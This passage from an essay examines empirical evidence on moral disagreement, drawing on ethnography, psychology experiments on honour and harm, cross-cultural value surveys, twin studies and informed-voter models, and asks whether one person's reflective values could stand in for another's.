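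Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long. One informant told Brandt, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this." Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain the lack of objection and couldn't find one. His informants didn't think that animals couldn't feel pain, or that animals were rewarded in the afterlife for their suffering. If anything, they thought of animals as closer to humans than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", but cautioned that ethnography is too uncertain to support much confidence in this.

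Brandt was right to name the beliefs that would have explained the disagreement and then ask about them. But he could rule out only the beliefs he thought of, and a belief that everyone in a community takes for granted may never come up in an interview. The informant's remark is also ambiguous, because adults let children do many things they wouldn't defend. White Americans of the time tolerated plenty of animal suffering on farms and in hunting, so Brandt may have found only that the two groups were used to ignoring different kinds of suffering.

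In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), Michele Moody-Adams doubts that fieldwork can establish a basic difference of this kind. As Duncker also argued, a fieldworker has to know what an act means to the people he is studying before he can say that he and they disagree about the same thing. She also stresses that cultures are not unified or clearly bounded. What Brandt reported as the Hopi attitude may have been only the attitude of the people who talked to him.

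Her point about cultures is a weaker objection than it might seem. To show that reflective values differ, we need only two people who would still disagree after reflection, whether or not their neighbours agree with them. Her doubt about meaning is harder to answer, but it sets a standard that is hard to meet, because we could suspect a hidden difference of meaning between any two people, even two who grew up in the same street.

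### Offence without harm

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality*, tried to rule out one factual source of moral disagreement, different beliefs about whether an act causes harm, by writing stories about acts that were disgusting or disrespectful but hurt nobody. In one, a family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. They asked 360 adults and children, from richer and poorer backgrounds in Brazil and the United States, about the stories. Students at elite universities mostly regarded the acts as matters of custom or personal taste. Most of the others, especially in Brazil, condemned them as morally wrong, and their emotional reactions predicted these judgements better than their beliefs about harm did.

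Different beliefs about harm therefore probably don't explain the whole disagreement. Whether the rest is a difference in values depends on how we interpret people's emotional reactions. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes Haidt's later work on "moral dumbfounding", which shows that people often immediately condemn an act such as consensual sex between siblings but can't state any principle or belief that explains why. They may value something they can't put into words, or they may be repeating a reaction they would drop after thinking about it.

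More experiments of this sort won't settle which description is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers regard emotion's influence on moral judgement as a distortion, while others think emotions sometimes help us judge well. Anyone who specifies a reflection procedure has to decide whether losing one's disgust counts as an improvement, and people who feel the disgust may decide differently from people who don't.

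### Honour and violence in the American South

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) described what is probably the best-known modern candidate for a fundamental disagreement. Some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and they think this is because the South has kept a culture of honour, in which a man loses his standing if he doesn't answer an insult with force. Herders from remote parts of Britain settled much of the region. Herds are easy to steal, and where no police could stop the thieves, a man protected his animals by being known as someone who would retaliate. Herding has since almost disappeared, but Nisbett and Cohen think southern parents have passed the attitude on.

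Several kinds of evidence support these claims. Among white southerners, homicide rates are higher in areas better suited to herding than to farming. White southern men are much more likely than other white men to be involved in killings that start with an argument, but no more likely to be involved in killings during a robbery. In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence an "extremely justified" response to various affronts, and to think less of a man who didn't respond violently.

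Nisbett and Cohen also sent letters to hundreds of employers around the country from an invented job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old man with one conviction. In some letters, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar about sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and then challenged him to step outside. In others, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. The researchers assessed 112 replies. Southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but replies to the thief did not differ by region. One southern employer called the killing "just an unfortunate incident" and invited the applicant to stop by.

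In a laboratory experiment at the University of Michigan, researchers measured hormones in the saliva of white male students from the American North and South. Between two samples, a man working for the researchers bumped into each student in a corridor and swore at him. The insult greatly raised the southerners' levels of cortisol, which is associated with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression. The northerners' levels hardly changed.

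Doris and Stich, and later Doris and Alexandra Plakias, argue that none of the usual explanations fits this case. Partiality doesn't explain it, because southerners seem willing to apply the code to everyone, including a stranger who writes to them for a job. They find no relevant difference in factual beliefs, since people in both regions would agree that the applicant's fiancée had betrayed him and that the word used in the corridor was an insult. They also know of no evidence that southerners reason worse than northerners. They tentatively conclude that the disagreement might well survive ideal conditions. They add that if two groups with so much in common would not converge, people from more distant cultures are even less likely to.

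The argument about facts is too quick, because a southerner might believe that a man who lets an insult pass will soon face something worse, while a northerner might believe that the trouble will end there. They would disagree about the consequences of walking away, as the herding explanation would lead us to expect. An employer also has to guess whether the applicant will fight again. We can't tell from the replies which of these beliefs the employers held, and employers horrified by the letter may not have replied.

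Other critics question whether the studies found a moral disagreement at all. Brian Leiter, Fraser and Hauser suggest, according to Fitzpatrick, that the two groups may differ only in how readily they forgive violence, or in how far they think it permissible in a given situation. The hormone measurements can't settle this, since a man may be furious and still think it wrong to hit anyone. The survey answers are better evidence, because they are about whether violence is justified. But people could answer differently even if they shared a principle, such as that a man may defend himself and his family, because they disagreed about how much it allows.

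Doris and Stich consider what would happen if southerners became vividly aware that their code of honour leads to violence. Some might abandon it, and others might say that honour is worth the violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the burden of proof on the realist who claims that they would change their minds. That may be fair in a debate about realism, but it doesn't help us estimate how far values would converge, because both outcomes are possible until somebody finds out.

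### An innocent man and a helpful neighbour

Doris and Plakias also used a study in which researchers did ask about the facts. In this unpublished work, as Fitzpatrick reports it, Kaiping Peng and colleagues told Chinese students and American students of European descent about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Rioters will kill many people unless the authorities punish someone at once. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

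The two groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would cause suffering. This makes the study better evidence than the employers' letters. But the questions covered only the most obvious facts, and the students could still have disagreed about whether the deception would be discovered or how the authorities would use this power in future. Fitzpatrick also points out that both groups seemed to value individual liberty and social harmony. By blaming the townspeople, the Chinese students implied that somebody had wronged the innocent man. If the groups differ only in how much weight they give to liberty and harmony, Anna's share of value under someone else's choice could still be quite high.

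Fraser and Hauser think a study by Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser (2010) is a stronger case than the honour studies. Most Westerners judge it worse to cause a harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing. Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, did not make this distinction, but urban Mayan people nearby and Westerners who took part online did. Fraser and Hauser prefer this example because it concerns whether a distinction matters morally at all, whereas the honour studies may have measured only how strongly people disapprove.

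The comparison with urban Mayans suggests that way of life, not ancestry, explains the difference. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported that Abarbanell and Hauser suspected the cause was the rural community's close social ties and mutual obligations. An earlier finding by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron also fits this explanation: people who usually judge a harmful act more harshly than a harmful omission stopped doing so when the people involved were friends. Rural Mayans may have imagined the characters in the stories as neighbours with duties to each other, while Westerners imagined strangers.

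If that is what happened, the groups were judging different situations, and everyone might agree that abandoning a friend is as bad as hurting one. But rural Mayans might instead believe that people have such duties to strangers too, which would be a real disagreement about how far our duties extend. Researchers could separate these possibilities by telling every participant exactly how the characters know each other. Doris and his colleagues, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, still defend their reading of the honour studies and accept the Mayan result as a compelling example of a cultural difference in moral judgement. Whether that difference is fundamental depends on how the participants imagined the characters knew each other.

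Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared moral judgments in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, with those in one urban and one rural Western society. In both Western societies, people judged an act very differently depending on whether the agent intended it, but in some of the small-scale societies intention had little or no effect. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that we can compare people's scores on such stories across societies without detailed knowledge of how each group understood them. People may interpret the same question differently, so using a standard method doesn't solve Duncker's problem.

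### What we can conclude from an unexplained disagreement

In all these studies, researchers look for known errors, find none and conclude that the remaining disagreement is about values. The more errors their checks would miss, the weaker this inference is.

Suppose half of a hundred moral disputes rest on errors and the other half on different values. If our checks catch 80% of the errors, they remove 40 disputes and leave 60, of which 50 (83%) rest on different values. If the checks catch only 40% of the errors, 80 disputes remain and the proportion falls to about 63%. The result also depends on how common we assumed errors were to begin with. If only ten of the hundred disputes rest on different values, checks that catch 80% of the errors leave 28 disputes, and those ten make up 36% of them. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why readers who start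 with different assumptions can reasonably disagree about whether the same study is persuasive.

Researchers also didn't choose these cases at random. Fitzpatrick complains that Doris and his colleagues discuss only research that found disagreement, and cites John Mikhail's work on striking similarities across cultures in how people judge physical attacks. Even if every disagreement above were fundamental, we would not know how common fundamental disagreements are.

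Fitzpatrick's main objection is that the studies overlooked an important shortcoming, lack of reflection. He relies on a psychological model that Stich himself developed with Chandra Sripada, which fits the evidence that most moral judgements are quick and automatic, with little deliberation. A southerner who admires a man for fighting and a northerner who is appalled may never have tested their reactions against their other beliefs. If so, they are far from reflective equilibrium, and their disagreement is weak evidence about what they would think if they reached it. Fitzpatrick claims only that Doris and his colleagues have more work to do. His objection also gives us no reason to expect agreement, because the views of people who have never reflected on their values are weak evidence about whether they would agree or disagree after reflection.

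Leiter addresses this by looking at moral philosophers, who have reflected more than most people and still disagree about whether consequences alone make an act right. This deals with the lack of reflection, but errors are again hard to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that descriptions of the proper method are vague, so we can't easily tell whether a particular philosopher has used it competently, and that philosophers disagree about whether to use it at all. Derek Parfit thought it too early to give up hope of agreement, because people had practised secular moral reasoning for only a short time.

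Replies like Parfit's carry the opposite risk. If the only evidence that southerners have made a mistake is that they still disagree with northerners, no finding could count against the claim, and a southerner could make the same claim about northerners. Demanding ideal conditions can also protect the prediction that people would agree from any counterevidence. Fitzpatrick observes that realists can't set conditions that no human could meet, but that the weaker the conditions are, the more obvious it is that disagreement could persist.

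A claim of hidden error becomes testable when its author says what the error is, how we could detect it without looking at the disputed verdict, and what should happen when someone corrects it. The suggestion about southerners and insults can be tested this way. We could ask people in both regions what they expect to happen to a man who walks away, then compare southerners and northerners who expect the same thing. If the regional difference in verdicts disappeared, the factual explanation would gain a lot of support, especially if changing people's expectations also changed their verdicts. If the difference stayed as large, that explanation would be doubtful, and its defenders should say so before suggesting another.

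Errors may also account for only part of a disagreement. Suppose Anna and Ben corrected their forecasts about euthanasia and came closer to agreeing, but still disagreed. People who expect convergence and people who don't would both cite this case, since the disagreement shrank but didn't disappear. How well Anna's values predict Ben's depends on the disagreement that remains.

### When bias produces agreement

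People can agree because they share a bias, although most of this debate treats bias as a source of disagreement. Nearly everyone who eats meat has some interest in believing that the suffering of farm animals matters little, and nearly everyone alive has an interest in using resources that later generations might need. When a whole community shares such an interest, nobody raises objections that would draw attention to the bias, because animals and future generations take no part in the discussion.

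Removing a shared bias could therefore increase disagreement. Suppose Anna and Ben both eat meat and have never thought much about it. If they reflected on it with no stake in the answer, Anna might decide that an animal's pain counts as much as a person's, while Ben might decide that animals have no claim on us. Their present agreement would have hidden a difference in values. Anna could stand in for what Ben wants now but not for what he would want after reflection, and a survey of their current views would not reveal this.

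Power can also produce agreement. Fitzpatrick notes that globalisation might reduce moral diversity by letting one culture dominate the others, but says this isn't the kind of convergence philosophers mean. The same doubt applies to past agreements. Michael Smith, a realist, argues that moral argument has tended to bring people to agree in the past, and so would probably resolve many of today's disputes among fully rational people. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* focuses on this inference, which works only if people came to agree because of the arguments. If they agreed because one side won a war, controlled the schools or outlived its opponents, their agreement is no evidence of what reasoning would do.

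Evolution is the most general shared cause of people's moral beliefs. *Evolution and Moral Disagreement* examines the idea that humans would have held different moral beliefs if they had evolved differently. For realists, this raises the same worry as Singer's explanation of the footbridge judgement, that people may agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. It matters to antirealists too, because if humans agree because of evolution, their agreement is no reason to expect creatures with a different evolutionary history to share their values.

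Sauer (2019) argues in *The Argument from Agreement* that moral agreement, rather than disagreement, counts against moral realism. He claims that people disagree about morality much less than philosophers suppose, whereas we would expect a lot of disagreement if people were trying to discover moral facts that don't depend on anyone's mind. If people do agree this much, that would give some support to using one person's values as a proxy for another's, provided that the agreement doesn't depend on biases that reflection would remove.

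## How alike people's values are before reflection

Researchers have asked hundreds of thousands of people around the world what they care about, which allows a partial check of Sauer's claim that people disagree less about morality than philosophers suppose. The answers describe people's present values, which may differ from those they would hold after reflection. But any reflection would have to start from present values, and someone who wants to use her own values as a proxy for a stranger's has little other evidence.

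### A widely shared order

Much of this research uses a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. People rate 56 or 57 values, such as honesty, wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their lives, from -1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Researchers group the values into ten broader types and average the ratings within each type. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared these averages in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, and among about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54.

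The order of importance was much the same in most places. Benevolence, which covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty, came first. Self-direction and universalism (Schwartz's term for concern about everyone's welfare) came next, and power, which includes wealth, came last. In the 13 national samples, the correlation between one nation's ten ratings and those of the other nations averaged 0.92, where 1 would mean that the ratings rise and fall in perfect step. The lowest correlation, for Chile, was 0.80.

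The main exception was Africa. Student samples from six African nations correlated only 0.73 on average with the worldwide order, and all the black African samples rated conformity above everything else. The African student samples closely resembled each other (0.94), so they seem to share a different order. Schwartz and Bardi found signs that respondents in a few places, including Nigeria and Uganda, struggled with the abstract task, which probably explains part of the gap.

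All these figures compare national averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Suppose each person's ratings are the sum of a shared profile and personal quirks, and that the quirks vary as much as the profile does. If we pick two people at random, their ratings will correlate at about 0.5. If we average 200 people in each of two countries, the quirks largely cancel out, and the averages correlate at 0.995. So Schwartz and Bardi's results are compatible with a lot of disagreement between individuals, and Anna needs to know about individuals to decide something for Ben.

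People who put benevolence first may also want different outcomes. Schwartz and Bardi distinguish benevolence, which is mainly about family and other people one is close to, from universalism, which is about everyone, especially outsiders. Benevolence is therefore largely a self-referring value, so two people who both give it the top rating may still be rivals. Universalism would make a better proxy, and it ranks high, but Schwartz and Bardi suggest that it may threaten solidarity within a group when groups are in conflict.

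*Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11, in four European countries, the United States and New Zealand, already ranked values in the order typical of adults. Few of them can have thought about their values for long, so we shouldn't assume that adults reached their agreement by reasoning.

### Differences between countries and between people

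Studies often report that two groups' values differ "significantly", which is easy to mistake for "greatly". It means only that the difference between the averages is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. Suppose we ask 1,000 people in each of two countries to rate the importance of obedience. The averages are 4.0 and 4.3, and in both countries the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference is more than four times its standard error, which makes it highly significant. Yet the two curves overlap by 92%, and a random person from the country with the higher average would give a higher rating than a random person from the other country only 56% of the time.

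In Schwartz and Bardi's data, teachers and students ranked the ten types of values in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, but their ratings differed significantly on eight of the ten. Teachers cared more about security and tradition, and students more about pleasure and independence.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much values vary across countries and how far people within a country share them. They used three surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere gave high ratings to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity values seemed likely to be shared within a culture and to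 differ between cultures.

The share of variation in people's values that lies between countries depends heavily on the subject. In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) calculated this share for 243 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. The share averaged 31% for questions about sexuality, 26% for religion and 9% for science and technology. Even where countries differed most, they accounted for less than half of the variation.

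These percentages imply that two people from the same country can differ nearly as much as two people from different countries. If 31% of the variation in views on sexuality lies between countries, the other 69% lies within them, so the typical gap between two compatriots is 83% (the square root of 0.69) of the typical gap between people from different countries. This probably overstates how much compatriots differ, because misread questions and careless answers add to the variation within a country but mostly cancel out in national averages.

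A low percentage also doesn't mean that people agree. If half the people in every country wanted strict discipline for children and the other half wanted none, every country would have the same average, so none of the variation would lie between countries. Palikot and her colleagues would count the question as culturally universal, but Anna would have only an even chance of guessing Ben's answer from her own.

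Disagreement within countries is also mostly about culture. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to sort respondents in each country into the two groups that best separated their views. They measured how far apart the groups' views were, how much the members of each group agreed with one another, and how close the groups were in size. Across the world, cultural issues divided the groups most. In less developed countries, most people tended to fall into the culturally conservative group, while in more developed ones the groups were more liberal and closer in size.

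The algorithm always produces two groups, even in a country where opinion is spread evenly, so its output isn't evidence that each country contains two camps. The measure is more useful for showing whether people who disagree about one issue also disagree about others. Young and colleagues contrast a society in which everyone's opinions are random with one that has two groups who mildly disagree about everything. In the second society, Anna could learn much about a stranger's other views from his answer to one question. She couldn't in the first, even though opinions on each question may vary more there.

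### Rules about cooperation

Questionnaires mostly reach people who can read and are used to rating abstract words. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used anthropologists' written records instead. They started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, distinguishes several such problems, and from these they derived seven kinds of behaviour that the theory predicts people everywhere will regard as good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess.

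They then examined records from 60 societies. Every moral judgement they found about these behaviours was favourable. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and equally often across the regions of the world. ProSocial World (2018) published a popular summary that goes further, claiming everyone agrees that "promoting the common good, is the right thing to do".

That claim doesn't follow from the findings. Helping one's own group isn't the same as promoting the common good, and two groups that both value loyalty may fight each other. The seven rules also often conflict within a society. A manager who hires her nephew over a better candidate helps her family but treats the other candidate unfairly. Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn cooperation only when it interferes with some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank.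 But people who believe in both helping family and being fair could still disagree about which cooperation is larger, or about how far the manager may favor her nephew.

The agreement also weakens when the rules become more specific. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity, but in earlier data they cite, just over half of societies (90 of 168) regarded vengeance by a victim's relatives as legitimate.

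How much agreement researchers find depends on which behaviours they study. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises Curry and colleagues' theory for neglecting disgust and related moral ideas about purity. Curry and colleagues leave purity out because they see no link between it and cooperation. But people often moralise sex and religion in terms of purity, and Palikot and her colleagues found the largest differences between countries on these subjects. A list of moral rules that included purity would probably look less universal.

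People's judgments of individual acts show a similar pattern. Barrett and colleagues found that ten societies differed in how much weight they gave to intentions, but people in all of them took an agent's intentions or excuses into account to some degree. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people tended to judge a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. If everyone cares most about wrongs done nearby, people in different places will want different wrongs put right even though they share a disposition.

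### Whether values have been converging

Some people expect values to converge because moral views have already changed in one direction. Most societies once accepted slavery and the subordination of women, and few would now defend slavery. Forethought notes that even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed strange 200 years ago. If people changed their minds because they became wiser and better educated, more education might bring their values closer still.

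In recent decades, however, national values have moved apart on many questions. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For 40 questions asked in every wave, they measured how widely the national averages were spread each time. The spread grew for 27 of the 40. It grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% for whether euthanasia is, and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

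Most of the divergence between countries came from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant while others changed less or moved the other way. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Neighbouring countries became more alike over the same period, and disagreement within countries showed no general trend. The divergence slowed over time, and on the most divergent questions it levelled off in the last few survey waves.

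Jackson and Medvedev note that different questions might give a different result. Their findings are also compatible with those of Schwartz and Bardi, because general values and views about particular acts can change separately. For example, people in Australia and Pakistan might all rate honesty above wealth while disagreeing more and more about divorce.

A growing gap may be temporary if everyone is moving in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Canada can't go beyond 1, so if both trends continued, Hong Kong would eventually catch up. *Cultures and Persons* describes supporting work by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who found that values favouring personal freedom had risen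 in almost every nation sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. But he had to extrapolate for years with no survey, and Jackson and Medvedev report that support for the most divergent of these values was stable across Asia and Africa.

Even where views have converged, Forethought doubts that reflection was the cause, and its essay offers several other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries industrialised first and won the major wars, in which case history could easily have gone another way. They may suit post-industrial economies, and so might lose their appeal if the economy changed. Or globalisation may have given countries more reason to conform, because it is easier to trade and keep the peace with people who share one's morals. Canada and Hong Kong count against the simplest form of the economic explanation. Both had incomes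 of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020, yet their values moved further apart on homosexuality.

Forethought also objects that modern people are bound to see a trend towards modern values as progress, since they learned their own values from it. This is a good reason to doubt that the trend leads to the truth, but it doesn't count against convergence. A related and more damaging objection is that people who approve of the trend may be overlooking parts of it. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, might regard the fall in family size as an enormous loss. By Forethought's estimate, the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. And farmers now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900.

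The methods that brought about past reforms may not work for the remaining disagreements. Forethought notes that many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do this. If slaveholders and their opponents came to agree partly because enslaved people resisted, their agreement is weak evidence that people would agree about a group that can't resist.

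### The psychological unity of humankind

Evolution gives us a reason, independent of surveys, to expect people's values to be similar. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made this argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), and Yudkowsky used it in his essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008).

A complex adaptation, such as the eye or the capacity for fear, needs many genes that work together. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, so if two parents had eyes built to different designs, their child would inherit parts that didn't fit together. In Yudkowsky's example, an adaptation needs six genes, each carried by a tenth of the population, so the chance that one individual has all six is one in a million. A gene that helps only when the other five are present would almost never help, so natural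 selection could not favour it.

Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve one step at a time. One gene spreads because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has it, a second gene that depends on it can spread, and so on. By the time the adaptation is complex, nearly everyone has all its parts. People can still differ in features that a few genes can change without breaking the design, such as height. They can also differ when a simple switch selects between designs whose genes everyone carries, as with sex.

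If human motives depend on complex adaptations, this argument helps answer Carlsmith's worry that another person might lack something essential to Anna's values. Nearly every human should have the machinery for sympathy and boredom, though an alien might have neither. Katja Grace's comparison with faces is then about right, since people's values will differ in their proportions more often than they lack a feature. The argument doesn't show that aliens or artificial minds would have the same machinery, so it fits the hypothesis that only humans would converge.

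The argument has some gaps. A single mutation can't build a complex mechanism, but it can disable one, which is why a few people are born unable to feel pain. Some people might lack a moral emotion for similar reasons. More importantly, people with the same mechanisms can care about the same things to very different degrees, and the argument places no useful limit on how large those differences can be.

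Twin studies show that genes affect how much importance people give to different values. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins' ratings of the importance of tradition correlate at 0.4 and fraternal twins' at 0.2. If both kinds of twins have equally similar environments, identical twins' extra genetic similarity must explain the difference of 0.2. That extra similarity covers only half of the varying genes, so researchers double the difference and attribute 40% of the variation in ratings to genetic differences.

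In *Work Values*, Keller and colleagues (1992) studied twins raised apart and attributed about 40% of the variation in what they wanted from work to genetic differences. In *Beyond Culture and the Family*, Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020) reviewed twin studies of personal values and put the genetic share at roughly a quarter to a half. Growing up in the same family explained little of the variation. The rest came from experiences the twins didn't share and from measurement error.

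These figures don't refute Tooby and Cosmides, because they describe only the variation between people. Genes could explain 40% of a tiny variation or of a huge one, just as they explain much of the variation in height among people who share the same basic anatomy. But the figures make it harder to treat every difference in values as a mistake. If Ben gives more weight to security because he was born more anxious than Anna, learning new facts may not change that. He might decide on reflection to discount his anxiety, or he might regard it as part of who he is.

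The same machinery can also produce different values from different experiences. All healthy children can learn a language, but which one they speak depends on what they hear. Similarly, if all children tended to adopt the customs of the people around them, children in different places would grow up to defend different customs. Jackson and Medvedev describe a related idea, "evoked culture", in which people adopt norms that suit local conditions such as scarcity or disease. If danger leads everyone to value obedience more, people in a besieged town and a peaceful one may disagree only because their circumstances differ, as in Duncker's cases. Their disagreement would be harder to resolve if growing up under siege left people attached to obedience for life.

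### Agreement about means and agreement under pressure

Forethought's main objection to relying on present agreement is that much of it concerns goods such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Two groups with different ultimate aims might both want to start by ending easily curable diseases and extreme poverty. They could cooperate for a long time, but then what one group wants next may rule out what the other wants most.

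This objection fits some of the evidence better than the rest. Wealth and power are useful for nearly everything, yet people in Schwartz and Bardi's samples put them last. So respondents weren't just ranking goods by how useful they are to the person who has them. But Schwartz and Bardi also explain the ranking by usefulness, in this case to the group. They suggest that parents and leaders teach benevolence because groups can't survive without cooperation, and accept some pleasure-seeking because people who get nothing for themselves stop contributing. If so, people everywhere may value honesty partly because every society has needed it so far. They might disagree about how much honesty matters for its own sake if their society no longer depended on it.

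To find out whether people want freedom or honesty for its own sake or for what it leads to, a survey could ask about cases where it no longer brings its usual benefits. Researchers could ask people whether they would still want to make their own choices if a wise adviser always chose better for them, or whether they would still want to know the truth if a comforting falsehood had no bad effects. Asking people only to rate "freedom" or "honesty" can't separate the two motives.

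Forethought also argues that pressure to conform makes people's values look more alike than they otherwise would. Anyone who expresses unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. People who conform outwardly also often come to believe what they say. For example, the Mormon Church once treated polygamy as a defining religious practice. Under pressure from the US government, its president announced in 1890 that God had revealed that Mormons should stop, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

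*What Kinds of Value Motives* distinguishes people's own values from those they think others expect of them, and a rating of personal importance may reflect either. Schwartz and Bardi defend their ratings with evidence from Finland and Israel, where people more inclined to present themselves in a good light did not systematically rate socially approved values higher. They also cite studies in which people's ratings predicted their votes and purchases. This evidence suggests that most respondents are sincere. But modern Mormons who disapprove of polygamy are sincere too, and evidence of sincerity can't show whether they would disapprove of it if nobody had pressured their church.

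Pressure to conform can also make people's values look more different than they are. A Pakistani who privately sees nothing wrong with divorce may not admit it to an interviewer, and an Australian who privately thinks divorce is wrong may not either. If people in each country shift their answers towards the local norm, they will look too similar to their compatriots and too different from foreigners. So we can't assume that people would disagree more without this pressure.

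We can learn a good deal about people's reflective values from surveys if where people start affects where they end up. The results are strong evidence against the idea that humans begin with unrelated values. They also suggest that Anna should be careful about assuming a stranger agrees with her on sex, religion and obedience. She can't use them to work out what share of the value she would get if the stranger made the choices, because ratings, like lists, leave out the trade-offs. Most people have also reflected very little on these questions, so even if we measured their present trade-offs precisely, we wouldn't know how much reflection would change them.

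## What happens when people learn more and deliberate

Nobody has observed a person reach her reflective values. Formal models can simulate a simplified version of reflection for any length of time, but the evidence from real people comes from those who have learned a few facts, deliberated with strangers for a weekend, taken an ethics class or made a career of moral philosophy. These are weak approximations of ideal reflection. Most of the studies lasted between a few minutes and a few days, and the participants didn't choose the topics or the reading. Nearly all of the studies also measured opinions about policies or particular acts, which can change while a person's values stay the same.

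### Estimating what better-informed people would think

Some political scientists estimate what people would think if they were better informed, without teaching them anything. Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed votes*, did this for six American presidential elections. He used national surveys that recorded people's votes, characteristics such as age, income and religion, and how well informed about politics they seemed to the interviewer.

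Bartels fitted a statistical model that predicts a person's vote from these characteristics. He let the effect of each characteristic depend on how informed the person was, so being Catholic could push well-informed voters one way and uninformed voters the other. Then, for each respondent, he raised her information to the maximum, kept her age, religion and everything else the same, and calculated how she would probably have voted. Suppose 60% of poorly informed retired women in the South voted for the president, but only 50% of well-informed ones did. The model would then predict that a poorly informed retired woman from the South would have had about a 50% chance of voting for him if she had been well informed. The average of these predictions estimates how a fully informed electorate would have voted.

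On average, voters' chances of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what their chances were estimated to be if they had been informed. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters. The ten-point figure matters more for using one person's values as a proxy for another's, because a person's mistakes remain even when other voters' opposite mistakes cancel them out in the total.

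In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied a similar method to policy questions in the 1988 and 1992 surveys. He concluded that polls often misrepresent the mix of opinions in a society because people know little about politics on average and some social groups know much less than others.

Neither result implies that informed people would agree more. Suppose that 55% of the poor and 45% of the rich favour a tax among people who know little, and that 70% of the poor and 30% of the rich favour it among people who know a lot. Raising everyone's knowledge to the maximum would then widen the estimated gap between rich and poor from 10 points to 40. John Zaller described a real example in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). While American political leaders broadly agreed about the Vietnam War, well-informed people of all political leanings tended to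 support it. After the leaders split, well-informed liberals and conservatives disagreed about it more than poorly informed ones did.

Some of Zaller's well-informed people may simply have learned which position their own side took. But knowledge can also divide people for a better reason. *Political Knowledge* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2024) describes such knowledge as a resource that helps people find successful means to their fundamental political goals. If Anna wants to reduce inequality and Ben doesn't, they might both support a tax break until they find out who benefits from it. They would then disagree about the policy, though neither person's values had changed.

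The main weakness of these models is that nobody assigned knowledge to people at random. People who follow politics closely may also be more curious, more trusting or more attached to a party than others who share their age, income and religion. The estimated effect of information therefore includes the effects of all these traits. If Ben started reading the newspaper every day, he would learn what well-informed people know without acquiring their temperament.

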